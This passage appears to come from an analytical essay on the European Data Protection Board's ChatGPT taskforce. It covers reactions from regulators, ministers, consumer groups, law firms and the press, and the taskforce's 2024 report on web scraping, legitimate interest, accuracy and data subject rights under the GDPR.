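A week after the plenary, Helen Dixon, Ireland's Data Protection Commissioner, gave the best-known warning against bans. She told a Bloomberg conference that generative AI needed regulation, but that it was too early for "rushing into prohibitions that really aren't going to stand up" (Reuters, 2023). Her authority was still trying to understand large language models and where their training data came from. Dixon also pointed out that there were thousands of ChatGPT equivalents, a problem that a taskforce on a single product could do little about.

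Nobody has really tested Dixon's prediction, because the Rome court annulled the Garante's later fine without ruling on whether Italy was right to restrict ChatGPT.

### Politicians, consumers, lawyers and OpenAI

Two digital ministers opposed blocking ChatGPT. France's Jean-Noël Barrot preferred to regulate innovation to conform to French principles, according to Blocman. Germany's Volker Wissing saw great potential in generative AI and wanted the EU to finish negotiating its AI Act, the general law on artificial intelligence, that year. Neither minister could decide whether to block the service, because the supervisory authorities are independent of governments.

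Brink, Schwartmann and Voss (2023), in *Open letter to the US company Open AI*, also called Italy's order premature, because the authorities did not yet have a clear picture of how ChatGPT worked. But they wrote that OpenAI had so far failed to explain its product, and asked it to disclose the origin of its training data, the purposes of its processing and how it planned to finance the service. Stefan Brink had been data protection commissioner in Baden-Württemberg, Rolf Schwartmann chaired a German data protection society, and Axel Voss was a member of the European Parliament working on the AI Act.

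The consumer federation CECU had welcomed the AEPD's investigation but wanted faster action and a role for civil society in examining the risks. Its digital rights specialist, Anabel Arias, argued that authorities could not wait for the AI Act and should apply the precautionary principle. CECU also wrote that there was no regulation, overlooking the GDPR, under which the AEPD was acting. However, some of CECU's main concerns were manipulation and disinformation, which data protection law covers only in part. The taskforce did not meet CECU's request for a civil society role, since the EDPB recruited participants only from the authorities.

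Privacy professionals paid more attention to the Italian case than to the taskforce. IAPP (2023), the newsletter of their international association, treated the case as a test of whether existing European law was strong enough for regulators to assess an AI product, and expected it to inform the negotiations on the AI Act. It quoted the taskforce's purpose without comment. The law firm Reed Smith complained that data protection authorities were again slowing innovation, and argued that the GDPR, as a European law, needs uniform interpretation and guidance. A group like the taskforce could help with that if its members agreed.

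OpenAI does not appear to have commented on the taskforce. *European Data Protection Board Launches ChatGPT Task Force* notes that the company did not respond to a request for comment from the technology site Gizmodo. In its public statement that week, which was about Italy, OpenAI said it was happy that the Garante was reconsidering and hoped to make ChatGPT available there again soon.

### What the press expected

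Blocman repeated, almost word for word, Reuters' view that the taskforce could be a first step towards a common policy. The Reuters story also has the only inside account of the plenary, from an unnamed source at a national authority who was not authorised to speak to the media. The source said the countries hoped to align their positions, but that this would take time. According to the source, they wanted to create general policies that "are transparent", not to punish OpenAI or make rules affecting it.

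Some of this is hard to reconcile with the minutes. The source described the people at the meeting as policy experts who exchanged ideas, not decision makers, yet they adopted a binding decision on Facebook that day. The taskforce was also set up to cooperate on possible enforcement actions, which can end in fines. The source may have been describing the mood of the ChatGPT discussion or have known about the separate plan for a general mandate on generative AI. The prediction that alignment would take time was right.

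Other outlets overstated the taskforce's mandate. SiliconANGLE's *European Data Protection Board launches task force to investigate ChatGPT* (2023) gets the purpose wrong in its headline but quotes the actual purpose a few paragraphs later. Gizmodo wrote that the taskforce would "monitor" ChatGPT. AFP more accurately said it would help countries harmonise their policies, but called the EDPB the EU's "central data regulator", which suggests a power over companies that it lacks. Anyone relying on the headlines would have expected the taskforce to reach a verdict on ChatGPT.

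### The status of the report and its questionnaire

The EDPB's members adopted the taskforce's report on 23 May 2024, thirteen months after the taskforce was created. The Board announced it the next day in *Facial recognition at airports*, a press release mainly about airports. The press release described the report's contents as "preliminary views" that did not prejudge any authority's analysis in its own investigation. The Garante, for example, could still find that OpenAI had broken the law on a point that the taskforce had treated mildly.

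*ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB* (Varley, 2024) quotes a statement that the positions "reflect the common denominator" on which the authorities agreed. This limits what readers can infer from questions the report leaves unanswered, since the taskforce's members may have disagreed or may have been waiting for the facts.

The annex contains a common questionnaire, which the EDPB called a possible basis for the authorities' exchanges with OpenAI. The law firm Philip Lee described it as five pages of very detailed questions. The questions cover the legal basis for processing, information given to the people affected, security, retention periods and individual rights, and several authorities had already sent them to OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *EU data watchdogs tell OpenAI there's more work to do on ChatGPT*.

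The taskforce's questionnaire may have drawn on the German one. Hansen (2023), in *AI and Data Protection*, a talk from August 2023, presented a single list of topics for the German and European questions, dating from April 2023. Hansen recommended joint questionnaires because every authority was competent to investigate OpenAI. The taskforce's questionnaire was probably its most practical result, because it addressed the members' original wish to streamline enforcement. It could save OpenAI from answering the same point in many different forms and make its answers to different authorities comparable, though no authority had to use it.

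### Web scraping and legitimate interest

The taskforce's most important legal question was whether OpenAI could lawfully collect personal data by web scraping, the automated copying of public web pages. The taskforce divided ChatGPT's processing into five stages, listed in Global Relay's *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges*: collecting training data, pre-processing them, training, handling prompts and output, and training on prompts. The division is useful because a company's legal basis might be good for answering a user's question but poor for copying a stranger's blog.

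OpenAI relied on legitimate interest as its legal basis for scraping. This basis requires that the interest is legitimate, that the processing is necessary for it, and that the company's interest is balanced against people's rights. The balancing test takes account of what people could reasonably expect.

The taskforce wrote that safeguards could tip the balance in OpenAI's favour. Its examples, quoted in 5 Essex Chambers' *First GDPR compliance report by the European ‘ChatGPT Taskforce’* (2024), were defining precise collection criteria, excluding certain categories of data or sources such as public social media profiles, and deleting or anonymising personal data before training.

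The rules are stricter for special categories of data, such as data about health or sexual orientation. One exception allows a company to process such data if the person has "manifestly" made them public. The taskforce held that data don't qualify just because they are publicly accessible, which makes sense, since someone else may have posted them. It suggested filtering out special categories of data.

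OpenAI also relied on legitimate interest for training on users' prompts and uploaded files, as Ashurst's *EDPB ChatGPT Taskforce Report* notes. Users could opt out, but the taskforce wanted OpenAI to inform them clearly and demonstrably that it might use their content for training.

### Fairness, transparency, accuracy and rights

The taskforce's main point on fairness was that OpenAI may not pass its own legal risks on to users. A clause in the terms and conditions making users responsible for what they type does not relieve the company of its duties. People will sooner or later enter personal data into a public chatbot, so OpenAI cannot defend itself by arguing that it had prohibited this. OpenAI had presented measures to deal with the problem, but Global Relay notes that the taskforce had yet to examine them.

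The taskforce was more lenient about informing people whose data OpenAI had scraped. In a passage quoted by Verdict, it accepted that contacting each person is usually not practicable or possible. The GDPR has an exception for such cases, though the controller must still protect people's interests, for example by publishing the information. The first of the Garante's April 2023 conditions had asked OpenAI for a similar measure.

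Accuracy was a harder problem because ChatGPT produces text from probabilities, so its answers may be biased or made up, and users are likely to take them as fact. The taskforce wanted OpenAI to tell users this explicitly, but said that such warnings, while helping people interpret the output, are "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle". A disclaimer alone would therefore not have answered the Garante's complaint about false statements, but the taskforce did not specify how accurate a chatbot has to be.

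People must also be able to exercise their rights easily. The taskforce noted that OpenAI offered erasure where correction was not feasible. It did not rule on this practice, but wrote that "technical impossibility cannot be invoked to justify non-compliance". The Decoder wrote that this could have far-reaching consequences, because a company cannot simply delete one person's data from a trained model. That reading is possible, but the taskforce stated a general principle and did not apply it to a particular request.

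### The critics and the open investigations

News reports again claimed too much. Verdict reported that OpenAI's scraping was "still not compliant" with EU law, although the taskforce had made no such finding. The barristers at 5 Essex Chambers read the same passages almost the opposite way, as opening a route for AI companies to operate within the GDPR. Their reading is closer to the text, because the taskforce would have had little reason to list safeguards if it thought scraping could never be lawful. But it did not find that OpenAI's own safeguards were adequate either.

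The main criticism of the report was that it left key legal issues unresolved. Global Relay wrote that this was still the case after a year, and that various national authorities had reportedly been waiting for the taskforce's recommendations. DailyAI summed up the answer to whether companies like OpenAI comply with the law as "maybe, maybe not". The question also mattered for other companies. Philip Lee found that Meta, Anthropic and Mistral relied on legitimate interest too.

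The taskforce answered that the national investigations were still open, so it could not yet describe the results in full. This is a good reason for not judging OpenAI, because a working group should not announce the outcome of cases that only national authorities can decide. It is a weaker reason for not saying when scraping for AI training is lawful, which the Board could have done without deciding whether OpenAI had met the conditions.

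The Board seems to have recognised this, because at the same plenary it decided to write guidelines on generative AI, starting with scraping. It adopted them more than two years later. The EDPB (2026) uses the same three conditions for legitimate interest and again suggests excluding certain categories of data, so it has kept the taskforce's preliminary views on these points. The law firm Reed Smith calls the guidelines the first comprehensive GDPR framework for scraping to train generative AI. They cover private organisations in general and do not establish whether OpenAI's scraping was lawful.
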